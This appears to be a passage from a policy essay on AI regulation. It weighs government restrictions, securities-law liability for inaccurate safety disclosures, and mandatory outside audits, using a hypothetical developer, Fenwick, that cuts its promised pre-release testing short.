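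The government has a case for moving quickly and keeping some details secret. If it had learned that Fable 5 could attack important systems, waiting months for a formal rule would have been reckless, and publishing the evidence might have helped attackers. But it could publish the level of ability that triggers a restriction while keeping the test questions secret, much as companies already publish thresholds for biological weapons. RANE also warns that restrictions on American models could shift sales to Chinese competitors, another reason to apply them only where the danger is clear.

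### What securities law adds

Companies that sell shares to the public face a further legal risk if they describe their safety practices inaccurately. That risk applies to Anthropic's prospectus, which includes a disclosure about the automated research threshold.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep the document from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that underwrote the offering can also be liable unless they show that they took reasonable care to check the statements.

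The sums can be far larger than the penalties in SB 53. Suppose Fenwick sells 50 million shares at $100 each, and its prospectus says that outsiders test every model for ten days before release. A newspaper then reveals that outsiders tested Fenwick's best-selling model for only four days, and the shares fall to $90. If all the buyers sue, they could claim up to $500 million, which is 500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Fenwick could reduce that amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

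Securities law also covers statements made after the offering, including blog posts and system cards if investors rely on them. Investors who sue over these statements must generally prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Lawyers who now check system cards for the risk of such suits may catch exaggerated claims, but they may also cut frank admissions that the company doesn't have to make.

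Securities law does not require a company to be safe. Fenwick could warn investors that it "may release models before outside testing is complete", release them untested, and have a good defence if shareholders sued over a fall in the share price. Courts also tend to treat general statements such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to support a claim. Securities law protects people who lose money on Fenwick's shares, so a town whose water plant was attacked with the help of a Fenwick model would have to sue under some other law. SB 53, by contrast, does not count a fall in share value towards the damage that can make an incident catastrophic.

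### Mandatory outside audits

Prosecutors and investors usually act after something has gone wrong, and they depend on evidence that the company holds. A law requiring outside audits would let auditors examine that evidence earlier. It would also give evaluators a right to the access they now negotiate with each company, so a company could not dismiss an evaluator for an unwelcome finding. And it would cover developers that have never invited an evaluator in.

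The first objection is cost. Six auditors at $500,000 each would cost Fenwick $3 million a year, or 0.15% of its revenue. Delay could cost much more. If a new model would earn $5 million a day, a four-week audit before launch would postpone $140 million in sales. A yearly audit that isn't tied to a launch would avoid most of this expense, but it would come too late to stop a bad release.

Finding enough auditors is a harder problem because qualified evaluators are already scarce. A law that suddenly required audits everywhere would draw in less qualified firms, and developers could pick the most lenient. Legislators could reduce that risk by having a public body assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers.

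Companies also worry about secrecy, and METR's two security incidents in 2026 partly justify that worry. But SB 53 already requires companies to explain their redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. An auditor could inspect those records on the company's computers and report confidentially to the state. That would protect trade secrets reasonably well, though the public would still have to trust the auditor's summary.

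The most serious objection to compulsory audits is that the methods aren't ready. Cotra's argument that AI has no equivalent of accounting standards is stronger for these audits, because a clean report would carry the state's authority. If the tests were saturated or the elicitation was poor, a certificate could make people more confident in a dangerous model. A law might also make companies keep running tests that researchers had abandoned.

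Auditors could begin with facts they can check using existing methods, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, which version of the model it tested, how many days the testers had, and whether the published results match the internal ones. In Fenwick's case, an auditor would find the missing six days in an afternoon. Judgments about whether a model had crossed a threshold could remain signed opinions, with reasons, until the methods for making them improve.

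A factual audit would be much less useful if Fenwick had already changed its promise to "an evaluation of appropriate length", because a four-day evaluation might satisfy that wording. A law on audits would also need to set a few minimum requirements, such as a testing period for the final version of a model, that companies can't amend even to meet a launch date. Regulators could change the number of days as testing improves.
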